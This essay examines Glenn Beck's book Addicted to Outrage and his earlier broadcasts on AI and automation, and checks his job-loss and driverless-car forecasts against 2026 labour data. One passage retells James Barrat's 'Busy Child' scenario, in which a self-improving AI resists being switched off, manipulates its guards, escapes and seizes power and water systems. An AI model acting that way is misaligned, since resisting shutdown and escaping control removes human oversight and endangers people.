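# Glenn Beck's "Addicted to Outrage" and its warnings about artificial intelligence and technology

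## Beck's views on artificial intelligence before the book, 2008 to 2018

*Addicted to Outrage* (September 2018) is a book about political anger by the American conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck. Beck argues that many Americans have become addicted to outrage and that social media reward the habit. In the second part, "Why we must fix this now", he says that artificial intelligence, automation and surveillance are about to change American life, and he wants the fighting to stop before they do. Beck had been talking about thinking machines on air for ten years when the book came out, and its warnings can be traced to his interviews, his reading and one of his earlier books.

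Beck built his early career in music radio. His programme on CNN Headline News opened on 8 May 2006. Morlino (2006) gave the debut a hostile review in *On his CNN debut, Beck misrepresented study, mocked guest, made suggestive remarks*, written for the liberal watchdog Media Matters. Beck moved to Fox News in 2009, left in 2011 and built his own outlet, TheBlaze. By early 2018 he was also on the radio for three hours every weekday. Press and Appearances' *Two interviews on future possibilities* (2025) gives the company's own audience figure of 64 million people for all its hosts combined.

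### The terms

Beck often uses "AI" to mean several different things. Narrow AI is a system that does particular tasks, such as recommending books or trading shares. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can do any intellectual task a person can. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a machine that far outperforms people at every such task.

The intelligence explosion is a proposed route from AGI to ASI in which a machine uses each improvement in its own ability to make the next, and quickly becomes far more intelligent than people. The English statistician I. J. Good named the idea. Barrat writes that Good first hoped such a machine would solve problems that threaten human existence, but came to think it was the greatest threat of all. Beck later urged his listeners to read Barrat's book, *Our Final Invention*.

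The singularity is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's name for the point at which technology changes so fast that it alters human life irreversibly. He envisions humans merging with machines, whereas Good's explosion could happen without people taking part. In WNYC Studios' *The Future Brain*, Kurzweil describes people becoming hybrids whose non-biological part gradually predominates, until by 2045 the combined intelligence of humans and machines has grown a billionfold.

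### Kurzweil and *Cowards*

Beck came to the subject through Kurzweil. He interviewed Kurzweil on CNN Headline News in May 2008, telling viewers he had been trying to book him for ten years. Kurzweil explained exponential growth with one of his own inventions, a reading machine for blind people that was the size of a washing machine in 1976 and fitted in a mobile phone by 2008. He returned in November 2012, on Beck's own channel. TheBlaze's *Ridiculously Accurate 'Futurist' Shares His Bold Prediction on The Glenn Beck Program* (2012) reported his predictions that machines would match human intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity would arrive in 2045. Beck remarked that they met every five years or so, and that each time more of Kurzweil's predictions seemed to be coming true.

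Beck believed Ray Kurzweil's forecast but distrusted Kurzweil himself. In their 2012 conversation, according to *Glenn Beck Interviews Ray Kurzweil* (Danaylov, 2012), Beck said that he used Yahoo and tried to avoid Google because anyone searching with Google was helping to create artificial intelligence. He asked what separated Kurzweil from somebody who had worked in the eugenics programme of the 1930s. "I am both celebrating and despise you," he told Kurzweil, adding that he did not know how it was going to end.

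*Cowards*, which Beck published in June of that year, is much more optimistic. A post on the web forum LessWrong, *Glenn Beck discusses the Singularity, cites SI researchers*, reproduces much of its last chapter, "Adapt or Die: The Coming Intelligence Explosion". Beck starts with a time traveller who shows an iPhone to scientists in 1678. They would think it was magic, he writes, and we are no better at imagining what comes next, because people expect the future to resemble the past. He argues that technology compounds like interest in a bank account, citing Moore's Law (computing power doubles roughly every two years) and Kurzweil's record of predictions. Beck says that 78 percent of Kurzweil's 147 predictions for 2009 were entirely correct. That score seems generous, since Kurzweil had predicted that most portable computers would lack keyboards by 2009, which was correct only if music players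 and phones count as portable computers.

Beck then turns from Kurzweil's singularity, which he finds rather vague, to the intelligence explosion. Once an AI is better than people at designing AI, it could make the next improvement itself. Among the experts he cites, Richard Sutton, a leading AI researcher, expected this near the middle of the century, and the philosopher David Chalmers gave it a 50 percent chance by 2100. Beck says such a machine might cure diseases in weeks. It might also have goals that people do not share, and people could no more bargain with it than chimpanzees can bargain with people. He writes that every kind of AI anyone knew how to build "definitely would not want the same things we do", and complains that humanity spends more on lipstick research than on this problem.

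That is a fair account of what a small group of researchers was arguing in 2012, because it draws on their work. The notes cite Eliezer Yudkowsky, Luke Muehlhauser, Anna Salamon and others around the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which worked on how to make a superintelligent machine safe. The chapter's politics are Beck's own. He argues that established businesses and officials will try to slow progress by making the public dependent on government, and that they will fail and leave the country unprepared. "The machines won't be the problem; humans will be," he writes. He says people must therefore become adaptable, because they may have to change how they work four, five or fifty times in a lifetime, and those who cannot or will not adapt "will be left behind".

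Readers on LessWrong, where many of the institute's supporters wrote, were astonished. One suspected a hoax and said that the chapter broke his model of the world. Another called it the best mainstream account of the institute's ideas he had seen. Several worried that Beck's name might put off donors and academics, or turn a technical question into a partisan one. A commenter recalled that Beck openly uses ghostwriters, so the chapter shows what he was willing to publish under his name but is weak evidence that he had read Yudkowsky himself.

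On air in 2013, Beck took the same position but sounded more worried. He called technology and its ethics the biggest issue of the next ten years, according to *Expert explains the ethical dangers of using technology to alter human nature* (2013), a page on his website. Press and Appearances' *What happens when machine overtakes man?* (2013) quotes him as saying, "The answer is not, should not, and cannot be regulation." He said people needed ethics, community and decency instead, because nothing was going to stop the technology.

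### Harari and the people without work

In May 2017 Beck interviewed Yuval Noah Harari, an Israeli historian whose book *Homo Deus* predicts that the next industrial revolution will create a "worthless class". In the transcript, *Will the Next Big Revolution Create a Worthless Class of Humans?*, Harari says that workers who lost their jobs to machines in the past could move to other low-skill jobs, as when a farmhand went to a car factory or a factory worker became a cashier. He argues that if the new jobs are in designing virtual worlds, a 50-year-old truck driver cannot make the move and becomes unemployable as well as unemployed. Harari means that such people would be worthless to the economy and to armies, not to their mothers or children. He thinks doctors, lawyers and teachers are at risk too.

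This is hard to reconcile with the advice in *Cowards*, which assumed that most people who were willing to adapt could do so. Beck did not dispute the point. He said that politicians who promised to bring jobs back were wrong, since progress had taken them, and that the great minds of the world were looking towards 100 percent unemployment. "Maybe not 100," Harari answered. Harari also rejected fatalism, saying that radio had served both Goebbels and democracies and that people still had choices to make about what AI would do.

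Beck also said something in that interview close to the plan of *Addicted to Outrage*. He said the tension in the country arose because the old structure of life no longer worked at the speed of the new technology, though people mistook it for a fight between left and right. He feared that those in power would seize that technology to keep control. Harari thought the new kind of control could be far more frightening than the old, particularly if decisions passed from dictators to computers.

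### The figures of November 2017

Six months later, Beck cited figures in a November 2017 broadcast, transcribed as *Technology Rescues People From Poverty*. The transcript begins with his praise for *Origin*, a Dan Brown thriller in which a trusted assistant turns out to be an AI. He then reads from *The Fragmentation of Society*, a 29 October newsletter by the financial writer John Mauldin of Mauldin Economics, which a friend had sent him. Mauldin (2017) expected more change in the next twenty years than in the last hundred, but Beck shortened the twenty years to ten.

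Beck told his listeners, "There is a loss coming of 3.4 million jobs by 2025," and added that this was from industrial robots alone. Mauldin's text has "up to 3.4 million", in a passage quoted from Scott Santens's essay *The Real Story of Automation Beginning with One Simple Chart*. Santens, who campaigns for universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work, had converted two economists' findings into a number of jobs. Mauldin told his readers that he disliked Santens's conclusions but found the work well researched. Beck did not name Santens or the economists, or tell his conservative audience that the number came from an argument for basic income.

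The economists were Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo. In *Robots and Jobs* (2017), they compared local labour markets across the United States between 1990 and 2007, and found that employment and wages fell more where local industries were more exposed to robots. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points, and wages by 0.25 to 0.5 percent. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, summarised this as between 3 and 5.6 jobs lost per robot. Beck read out 0.34, 0.5 and 5.6, the top of each range.

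The job loss by 2025 came from a scenario in which quadrupling the number of robots would lower the share of people in work by 0.94 to 1.76 percentage points. Santens's 3.4 million jobs corresponds to the upper figure; proportionally, the lower figure would correspond to about 1.8 million. The economists also cautioned that other industries might hire the displaced workers, which makes national totals hard to estimate. When the study appeared in a journal, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) put the effect on employment at 0.2 points, or about 3.3 workers per robot according to Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace?* On that estimate, the same scenario would eliminate roughly 2 million jobs. Beck could not have known about the revision in 2017, but the ranges were already available.

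His other large claim was that 90 percent of all driving in the United States would be "transportation as a service" by 2030, which he described as "an Uber service". Mauldin had found it in a report from RethinkX, a group that forecasts technological change. The executive summary of *Rethinking Transportation 2020-2030* (Arbib and Seba, 2017) predicts more specifically that self-driving electric cars owned by fleets will account for 95 percent of passenger miles within ten years of regulators approving self-driving vehicles. The 2030 date therefore depended on approval by about 2020, a condition Beck left out. He repeated the estimate of 5 million lost jobs but gave a $200 billion fall in national income as 200 million. He also omitted Mauldin's verdict that the report was "a little over the top", and perhaps more than a little, though plausible for 2035 or 2040.

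The changes mostly made the predictions sound more certain. Each retelling, from the economists' work to Beck's broadcasts, left out a range or a condition, so that a possible loss became a coming one. This does not show whether the predictions came true.

In the same broadcast, Beck called himself an "optimistic catastrophist". He explained that on the first half of the *Titanic*'s voyage he is the passenger nobody wants, who keeps talking about icebergs and the shortage of lifeboats, and that after the collision he tells everybody they will be fine if they get into a boat. The label describes him well, since before reading out the job losses he had spent several minutes on the fall in extreme poverty, from 94 percent of the world's population in 1820 to under 10 percent in 2015, and credited capitalism for it.

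Beck saved what he called the "really disturbing" part for after the break. Mauldin's letter moves from lost jobs to political division, with Pew Research Center charts showing the typical Democrat and the typical Republican moving apart between 1994 and 2017. Mauldin expected things to turn out well in the end, but he feared the transition, which he thought would take a generation at most, in a country where most families had less than $1,000 in savings. Beck therefore had an argument linking automation to political hatred ten months before *Addicted to Outrage* came out.

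### Barrat's "Busy Child"

Beck returned to the subject of superintelligence in January 2018. On the 16th he talked to William Hertling, a novelist who writes about the singularity. According to TheBlaze's *Listen* (2018), the questions included whether machines would replace doctors and whether people would be able to "opt out" of AI. The same month he urged his audience to read *Our Final Invention* by James Barrat, a documentary filmmaker. He was worried about apathy, and told his co-host, Stu Burguiere, that three pages would be enough to persuade anyone.

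Barrat's book opens with a story about an AI called the Busy Child, which is rewriting its own program on a supercomputer. Each rewrite takes minutes and makes it 3 percent more intelligent. Its makers have disconnected it from the internet. Two days after passing human level, it is a thousand times more intelligent than any person. Barrat reasons that a machine with any goal will seek energy and resources and resist being switched off, since it could not then reach its goal, so the Busy Child tries to escape. He compares its position to that of a person in a prison guarded by mice, who might promise them cheese or protection from whatever the cats are building. The AI has to persuade its guards only once. After escaping, it takes over power and water supplies and builds microscopic machines that turn matter into whatever it needs. It does not hate people, just as a farmer does not hate the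 field mice under his plough, but the waste heat from its work kills everything alive.

The arithmetic is consistent. At 3 percent per rewrite, a thousandfold gain takes about 234 rewrites, or one every twelve minutes for two days. But the machine would have to find another 3 percent every time, however much it had already improved, and Barrat assumes in his opening that it can. He offers the story as a warning about what could happen without careful preparation.

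Beck was hearing from the same circle as in 2012. *Our Final Invention* was endorsed by Muehlhauser, whose papers *Cowards* cites, and by Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder whom *Cowards* quotes on machines replacing people as the dominant species. Over six years, the emphasis had moved from the cures AI might bring to the danger that it might escape. The table of contents of *Addicted to Outrage* lists a chapter titled "The end of the human(ity) era", similar to the subtitle of Barrat's book, *Artificial Intelligence and the End of the Human Era*.

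## What the 2018 book says about machines, work and preparation

*Addicted to Outrage* came out on 18 September 2018, and nothing in the sales copy suggested that it discusses robots. Simon & Schuster's description is about political division, humility and twelve-step programmes. The book's page on Beck's own website has much the same text. It calls on Americans to overcome their addiction "before it's too late", with no explanation of what they would be too late for.

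According to its table of contents, Beck's *Addicted to Outrage* (2018) has 38 chapters in four parts. The first part, "We have a problem", has fifteen chapters. The second, "Why we must fix this now", gives the reason for the urgency in seven, including "The end of the human(ity) era", "Take this job and shove it" and "Mitt was right". The third, "Finding our unum", has nine and is named after the national motto *e pluribus unum* ("out of many, one"). The fourth, "Reconciliation", has seven.

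Chapter titles such as "Mitt was right" give little idea of the contents, but Beck's dated predictions are in the opening chapter, which his website offered as a free sample. Members of the public who reviewed *Addicted to Outrage* on Goodreads described parts of the technology section, though some were regular listeners to Beck's radio show and may have confused it with the book.

### The dated claims

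Beck's predictions about technology and work take up one short paragraph of the opening chapter, which is on Barnes & Noble's page for *Addicted to Outrage*. He writes that "a century of technological advancement will take place in a decade" and expects upheaval in every part of society. He says "entire industries are going to disappear" and, without naming a source, that "according to some, we are looking at 30 percent unemployment by 2030."

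On air in 2017, in *Technology Rescues People From Poverty*, Beck shortened Mauldin's twenty years to ten but marked the change as his own with the words "I contend". The book states the claim of a century of progress in a decade without that qualification. The claim is hard to test because Beck offers no way to measure a century of progress. To show how good life has become, the same chapter lists past improvements, including a rise in the share of American households with a computer from 20 percent at Bill Clinton's election to more than 80 percent when Barack Obama left office, 24 years later. Smartphones spread in about ten years, so a decade can change a good deal, but the spread of one device is much less than a century of technological progress.

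The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that has no job and is looking for one. The American labour force had about 162 million people in 2018, so the figure of 30 percent would have meant nearly 49 million out of work. At the worst of the Great Depression, the rate was about 25 percent.

The figures Beck had read on air the previous November imply far less than 30 percent unemployment. He cited 3.4 million jobs lost to industrial robots and 5 million lost to self-driving transport. Those are estimates of jobs lost to machines, whether or not the workers find other jobs. Even if all 8.4 million people kept looking for work and never found it, the unemployment rate would have risen from about 4 percent to about 9. Whoever predicted 30 percent must have expected machines to take over a much wider range of work.

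Later in the chapter Beck asks how much outrage there will be when "a third of our population cannot find a job" and cannot pay its bills. He no longer includes the qualifier "according to some", and he now refers to the population instead of the labour force. A third of the population would have been about 109 million people, or two-thirds of everyone working or looking for work, so he presumably meant a third of workers.

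### What readers found in Part Two

Mark Scheel writes in his Goodreads review that Beck distinguishes between AI, AGI and ASI and describes the danger of a superintelligence that people do not rigidly control. If so, Beck was more careful with the terms in print than he often was on the radio. Scheel concludes that everyone should unite in recognizing the need for control, but he does not report who would exercise it. That question is awkward for Beck, who told his audience in 2013 that regulation could not be the answer to dangerous technology. Without regulation, control would depend on the companies that build the machines.

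The nanobots come from Joe Vasicek, who likes Beck but accuses him of "doom porn". His example is a hostile AGI that sweeps the world with nanobots and turns everybody into grey goo, which he does not think we are anywhere near. Grey goo is an old name for what would remain after microscopic machines had copied themselves by consuming everything else. The scenario resembles the ending of Barrat's Busy Child story. But Vasicek listened to Beck's show and was writing about Beck's general obsession with catastrophe, so his example is weaker evidence about the book than Scheel's description of the three terms.

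Readers agree more on which subjects the book covers. Vasicek mentions AI, technology monopolies, a "looming unemployment crisis" and rivalries between countries that could end in war. A reader named John complains about chapters on artificial intelligence, universal basic income and Chinese surveillance technology. Ash Wilson remembers a section on job losses and "technological control". Surveillance would fit the fear Beck had expressed to Harari in 2017, that people in power would seize the new technology to stay in power. None of these readers reports whether Beck was for or against basic income.

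### The car that might want a vote

Kurt Pankau, who disliked most of the book, gives the fullest account of any single passage. In his paraphrase, you buy a self-driving car, ride to work in it and then send it out to earn money as an Uber. When it has an accident, Beck asks whose fault that is and who should hold the insurance. He suggests the car might buy its own insurance out of its fares, then asks whether a car with money may play the stock market and whether the government could tax a car that invests. Finally, he asks whether paying tax would mean the car is alive, and whether it may demand representation or even a vote.

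Fault was already a practical question. In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars had killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. A court can assign fault among the owner, the manufacturer, the software company and the ride service without deciding anything about the nature of the car.

Beck's main leap is to have the car buy its own insurance. A car that collects fares does so for its owner, but to buy a policy for itself it would have to own money and sign contracts, so the law would already have to treat it as a kind of person. The law can come close to this without any AI. In the 1960s one New York taxi owner divided his cabs among ten companies, two cabs to each, which limited what an injured person could claim. Such a company can insure itself, invest and pay tax, but it cannot vote.

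The tax part of the argument fails for the same reason. Companies and trusts pay tax, and nobody thinks they are alive. Foreign residents are alive and pay tax but cannot vote in federal elections, while many citizens who owe no income tax can. The people who demanded "no taxation without representation" believed they already had political rights, and paying a tax has never been enough to create those rights.

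The passage is better read as a warning that machines could gain rights step by step. Each step might be convenient, since a car with its own insurance fund would save its owner trouble, and legislators might never deliberately decide whether they wanted machines to have property and legal claims. That is a reasonable worry, and Beck returned to it years later when he campaigned against AI personhood, a legal status that would let an AI system hold rights. In 2018, by Pankau's account, Beck concluded only that people need to talk about these things. Pankau agreed, but criticized Beck for not doing so himself, writing, "Maybe, since you brought them up, you should actually talk about them!"

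### Outrage as a drug

Beck, a recovering alcoholic, models the book and its cure for outrage on Alcoholics Anonymous. The program's twelve steps include admitting that drinking has become unmanageable, trusting in a higher power, listing the people one has harmed and making amends to them.

In the chapter on Barnes & Noble's page, Beck attributes what he calls outrage addiction to the brain chemicals that social media release. He writes that a thumbs-up brings a surge of dopamine, a retweet brings serotonin and a new discussion thread brings oxytocin, so everyone who clicks "like" is "an unwitting dope dealer". He thinks the habit is worse than opioid addiction in one respect, because other people admire it, and he compares this to your mother finding out you were using cocaine and buying you more.

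Beck oversimplifies the chemistry by matching one substance to each button. He also wrongly says that the slang word "dope" comes from "dopamine". People called opium dope in the nineteenth century, decades before dopamine was named. His argument depends only on people repeating what earns them approval, and on their friends approving of anger.

The comparison with alcohol has a more serious problem. An alcoholic can give up drink entirely, but Beck accepts that outrage is sometimes justified, so his readers have to give up only some of it. They are more like compulsive eaters, who still have to eat. John looked for a way to tell when outrage is the right response and found none in the book.

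Beck applies the treatment to himself. He writes that finding things to be outraged about is part of his day job, and that in 2016 he was so sure about Donald Trump that he stopped listening to half the country. Readers say he later describes his regrets about his years at Fox News and his part in the Tea Party movement. They disagree about how closely he follows the twelve steps. Nolan thought each chapter covered one step, Scheel counted ten steps, and Pankau found no order in the book.

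### Recovery as preparation

Beck links outrage addiction with the machines in a sentence that Scheel quotes from early in the book. Unless Americans stop silencing one another, Beck writes, the country will not survive as they know it, and "time is much shorter than you think". Across this sentence and the opening chapter, his argument is roughly that enormous change is close, a divided country will handle it badly, and outrage addiction is what divides the country, so recovering from it is a way to prepare.

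The argument holds even if unemployment never reaches 30 percent, because a much smaller shock could strain a country in which people already hate each other. The urgency depends on the dates, since Americans could take their time if the change were fifty years off.

Beck supports the claim about division with examples of how little it takes to start a fight. People attacked a celebrity for her cornrows and a space scientist for his Hawaiian shirt. If Americans get this worked up over such things, he asks, "what happens when we actually hit real problems?" A better example, in a passage that Audrey, another reader, copied out, also shows how easy a divided country is to manipulate, whatever is happening to its jobs. In 2016 Russian operatives used Facebook to invite one group to protest outside an Islamic centre in Houston and another to rally there at the same time. Both groups turned up,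 and the confrontation cost the Russians an estimated $200.

Unity does not guarantee good decisions. In his opening chapter, Beck condemns Franklin Roosevelt's internment of Japanese Americans, who lost their homes and spent most of the war in camps without charge. The country was frightened and fairly united, and hardly anyone in Congress opposed the policy. Fear of machines could lead to an equally bad policy with just as much support.

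The weakest part of the argument is the claim that outrage addiction causes the division. Audrey also copied out Beck's figures on "landslide counties", where one presidential candidate wins by a wide margin. Less than a quarter of Americans lived in such places in 1976, and about half did by 2004. Facebook opened in 2004, to students at a few universities, and Twitter in 2006. Most of the sorting happened before either existed, so social media cannot have started it, although they may well have made the division angrier. The year before the book, Beck had instead told Harari that the tension came from old institutions failing to keep up with new technology. If that is right, technological change causes some of the anger, and treating the anger will not remove that cause.

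Scale is also a problem, because Alcoholics Anonymous works on one willing person at a time and Beck hopes for millions within a decade. Meanwhile, the press, platforms and politicians he blames would keep rewarding everyone still addicted to outrage.

### Whether calm is enough

Even if Americans could discuss basic income without shouting, they would still have to decide whether to have it, who should get it and who should pay. Calm people disagree about these questions because their interests differ. They might also agree on little about a superintelligent machine beyond the need for someone to control it.

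Beck can move from urging calm to proposing policy, as he does for immigration in the same opening chapter. He says that 70 percent of Americans, left and right, think it is wrong to break up families at the border, so the two sides are closer than they suppose. He then proposes about 500 judges, sitting in a kind of night court, to settle cases in ten to twenty-one days. Refugees would stay and others would go home. Adults without papers would take a DNA test to prove that the children with them were theirs, and the State Department would run advertisements in Latin America telling parents not to send children alone. He admits that part of the plan is a "Band-Aid".

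Beck's plan is open to dispute, and so is his history. He writes that Obama had the same policy as Trump, but it was the Trump administration's "zero tolerance" order of 2018 that made separating families routine. Still, the plan specifies a number of judges and a time limit. The opening chapter offers no such plan for the workers in those disappearing industries, and readers don't report one in Part Two. Camilla, a reader who admired the book and found it uncomfortable to read, says it doesn't resolve any of the present or future issues Beck raises. She thought it showed people how to change themselves until they could sit down with an opponent and discuss the future.

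That would prepare people, but only in a limited way. It would help a town agree on what to do after a factory closed, but it would not retrain anybody or give the town ideas to agree on.

### The reviews

Publishers Weekly's 2018 review of *Addicted to Outrage*, published the week after the book came out, was scathing. The reviewer thought that Beck deplored vitriol and then stoked it, and that he kept digressing into conspiracy theories and alarmism, particularly about "the robot takeover". The reviewer predicted that the book would inflame outrage more than calm it.

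*Book Review*, in the conservative Daily Wire, called Beck's book "thorough, hopeful, and full of wisdom". The reviewer accepted Beck's argument that quarrels over trivia had blinded people to larger common threats, and gave "an increasingly digitized world" as the example. Beck's own outlet, TheBlaze, then reprinted the praise in *Book review addicted to outrage by Glenn Beck* (2018). Neither publication was a neutral judge of Beck, and the Daily Wire's reviewer credits an earlier Beck book with changing his politics.

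Ordinary readers were kinder to the book than Publishers Weekly was. On Goodreads, 72 percent of its 567 ratings were four or five stars, though people who buy Beck's books tend to like him already. The technology chapters divided even his admirers. Vasicek thought they were the most interesting part. Another reader enjoyed the "ingenious futurism" but felt he had not got what he paid for, because most of the book was not about giving up outrage. Nolan was moved by Beck's account of himself, but he found the predictions amusing and preferred to wait before accepting them.

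Ash Wilson's reaction comes closest to what Publishers Weekly feared. The section on technology and lost jobs left her "far MORE outraged" than before. She decided that Beck intended this so he could show readers by the end what outrage was doing to them. John, who was less forgiving, felt that Americans seemed quite justified in panicking after several chapters on national ruin, and that Beck was worsening the problem he was trying to solve.

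Beck's best answer to the charge that the chapters on machines are off the subject is in the title of Part Two. An alcoholic stops drinking when he sees what he is about to lose, and seldom because somebody has explained that drink is bad for him. The chapters give the reader a similar reason to make peace this year instead of putting off something unpleasant, and John himself guessed that this was why they were there. It is a good answer, but the urgency is justified only if the predictions are sound, and Beck based his case for it on a number from people he did not name.

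## How the predictions stand in December 2026

### Thirty percent unemployment

Beck's prediction of 30 percent unemployment by 2030 is the easiest of his predictions to test, because the government publishes the rate every month. In November 2026 the rate was 4.0 percent, and Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) puts the number of unemployed people at 6.9 million. The labour force was 170.7 million in October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026), and shrank by about 178,000 in November, as Rainey (2026) reported in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*. At a 30 percent rate, 51 million people in a labour force of that size would be unemployed.

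The deadline has not passed, but the number of unemployed people would have to grow by about 900,000 every month for the rate to reach 30 percent by the end of 2030. The highest U.S. rate on record is 25 percent, in 1933, during the Depression. In April 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy, the rate jumped ten points in a single month to 14.8 percent, so a very fast rise is possible. But most of those workers were on temporary layoff and could be called back, unlike workers replaced by machines, and the rate was below 7 percent by the end of the year.

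A defender of Beck could correctly object that the official unemployment rate leaves people out. The rate fell in November because people left the labour force, which shrank by a million over the year. In October, 6 million people outside the labour force wanted a job, and 4.8 million part-time workers wanted full-time hours. Adding both groups to the unemployed brings the figure to about 10 percent. It passes 30 percent only if everybody over 16 without a job is counted, including students and the retired. That measure gives 41 percent, but it already gave about 40 percent when Beck was writing.

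Beck's figure may have come from confusing displacement with unemployment. In *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained*, written for the consultancy McKinsey, Manyika, Lund, Chui and colleagues (2017) estimated that automation could remove between 39 million and 73 million American jobs by 2030. They thought up to a third of the workforce might have to learn a new occupation, but expected most of these people to find other work. The study came out nine months before *Addicted to Outrage*, and its figure of a third resembles Beck's, but nothing shows that he used it.

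Job losses can be high while the unemployment rate stays low. American employers lay off or dismiss about 20 million workers in an ordinary year, and unemployment stays near 4 percent because most of them soon find other work. Even McKinsey's figure of 73 million jobs over thirteen years is under 6 million a year. Automated jobs do not reopen, so this comparison somewhat understates the effect of automation. Still, unemployment would reach 30 percent only if new jobs stopped appearing while old ones disappeared.

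Other forecasters have made less extreme predictions. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, warned in 2025 of 10 to 20 percent unemployment within one to five years, which would be a disaster but is well below Beck's number.

Beck also wrote that entire industries would disappear, without saying which or when. None of the major industries in the government's monthly jobs figures is close to disappearing. Information, which includes publishing, film and much of the software business, lost 33,000 of its nearly 3 million jobs between August and October.

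### Where AI has affected jobs

The best evidence of harm concerns people in their early twenties. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tracked between 3.5 and 5 million workers a month in the payroll company ADP's records. They sorted occupations into fifths by how much of the work a language model could help with or do. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Employment of young workers in the exposed jobs is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs, up from a gap of 15 percent a year earlier.

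Older workers show no such gap, and total employment at these firms rose by 6 percent. The gap among young workers comes from firms hiring fewer of them, and there has been no wave of dismissals. Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim to have proved that AI caused the gap. It shrinks when they allow for education, some of it began before ChatGPT was released, and it is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

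Raymond and Dillon (2026) come closer to isolating the cause in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*. They studied 5,414 multinational firms that already stored their code with GitHub when it launched Copilot, an AI coding assistant, for businesses in January 2023. Large firms tend to buy new software when an existing contract comes up for review. GitHub had set the review dates before Copilot existed, so whether a firm's review came early or late was close to chance. Firms with an early review were more likely to adopt Copilot and then hired fewer technical workers.

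Raymond and Dillon estimate that technical hiring fell 29 percent after a year at firms that adopted the tool because of the timing, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by roughly 40 percent, while hiring of experienced ones held steady. Layoffs did not rise, and the total number of technical staff did not change measurably. At least half of the drop in technical hiring since 2022 came from a slump that hit these occupations whether or not a firm had the tool, which is a reason to distrust simpler comparisons.

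The labor market looks calmer in Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (2026), Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in eleven occupations where chatbots were expected to matter most, and matched the answers to official pay records. They ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch. Young Danes in exposed occupations had lost ground too, but no more at workplaces that encouraged chatbots than at those that did not.

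The Danish and American results are compatible. Humlum and Vestergaard's records stop in December 2024, and they averaged over teachers, journalists and accountants, whereas Copilot is used for programming, which language models are unusually good at. Copilot's effect on junior programmers is therefore a poor guide to the whole labour market. Both studies also end before firms had today's AI agents, which can often finish a programming task that would take a skilled person a day, so the effects now may be larger than either study found.

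More recent figures on graduates are mixed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that employment among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI starts 5 points lower, and earnings 13 percent lower. Yet Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in unemployment among recent graduates as a whole in the summer of 2026, even after adding those who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Some graduates may be taking worse jobs instead of remaining unemployed. The official unemployment rate can also miss young people who never enter the labour market. Economists at the Dallas Fed traced most of the fall in employment in exposed occupations to fewer people moving directly into work from outside the labour force.

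*1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports the largest national estimate, a shortfall of 1.5 million white-collar jobs compared with the pre-pandemic trend. The researchers who produced the estimate think higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the gap. Even if AI caused all of it and each missing job meant one more unemployed person, the unemployment rate would rise by less than one percentage point.

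Beck was right that machines would take work from people. The losses are now concentrated among beginners in a few occupations, and his figure of 30 percent is very unlikely to be reached by 2030.

### Robots and driverless cars

In his 2017 broadcast, Beck said that industrial robots would eliminate 3.4 million jobs by 2025, a deadline that has now passed. Nobody can count those jobs directly, because nobody knows how many people would have had work without the robots, but the robots themselves can be counted. The scenario behind his figure assumed about five more robots for every thousand American workers, or some 800,000 in total. The International Federation of Robotics, in *World Robotics 2025*, counted about 34,000 installed in the United States in 2024, and the country has never installed much more than 40,000 in a year. Ten years at 40,000 a year would add 400,000 robots, if none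 of them replaced old ones. That many robots would have eliminated about 2.2 million jobs at the 5.6 jobs per robot that Beck read out, or 1.3 million at the economists' later estimate of 3.3.

That prediction failed because the robots did not arrive in the expected numbers. Manufacturing has added about 100,000 jobs since December 2025, partly because of spending on AI. In the same broadcast, Beck said the figure left out software, "especially" AI, and the clearest job losses have since appeared in software.

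His claim that 90 percent of American driving would be a paid service by 2030 has four years left and is nowhere near coming true. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, said in February 2026 that it was giving more than 400,000 rides a week in six metropolitan areas. That is an achievement, and in 2017 many people doubted it would happen at all. But even a million driverless rides a week, at ten miles each, would make up less than 0.02 percent of the more than 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year.

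Taxis and Ubers with human drivers also count as a service, but including them does not change the result. In a 2019 study for Uber and Lyft, the transport consultancy Fehr & Peers estimated that the two companies accounted for 1 to 3 percent of miles driven in six large metropolitan regions. The national share must be lower.

The other figures in the broadcast depended on the same change. Annual sales of new vehicles were predicted to fall to 5.6 million by 2030, and Americans bought about 16 million in 2025. Many of the 5 million jobs that were predicted to disappear belonged to people who drive for a living. Couriers and messengers gained 71,000 jobs between February and October 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, although transport and warehousing as a whole lost 13,000 in November.

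RethinkX can defend its driving forecast by pointing to a condition that Beck left out, that the ten years would start when regulators approved driverless cars. Regulators have given approval state by state, and California did not let Waymo charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco until August 2023. If the ten years are counted from then, the forecast runs to 2033.

### A century of progress in a decade

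Beck's decade ends in 2028. He did not say how to measure progress, so the verdict depends on the measure chosen. Economists would probably use productivity, the value of what people produce in an hour, and by that measure the claim is failing badly. At 2 percent a year, roughly the American rate, productivity grows about sevenfold in a century. To grow that much in ten years, it would have to rise by 22 percent a year, but it is still rising by about 2 percent.

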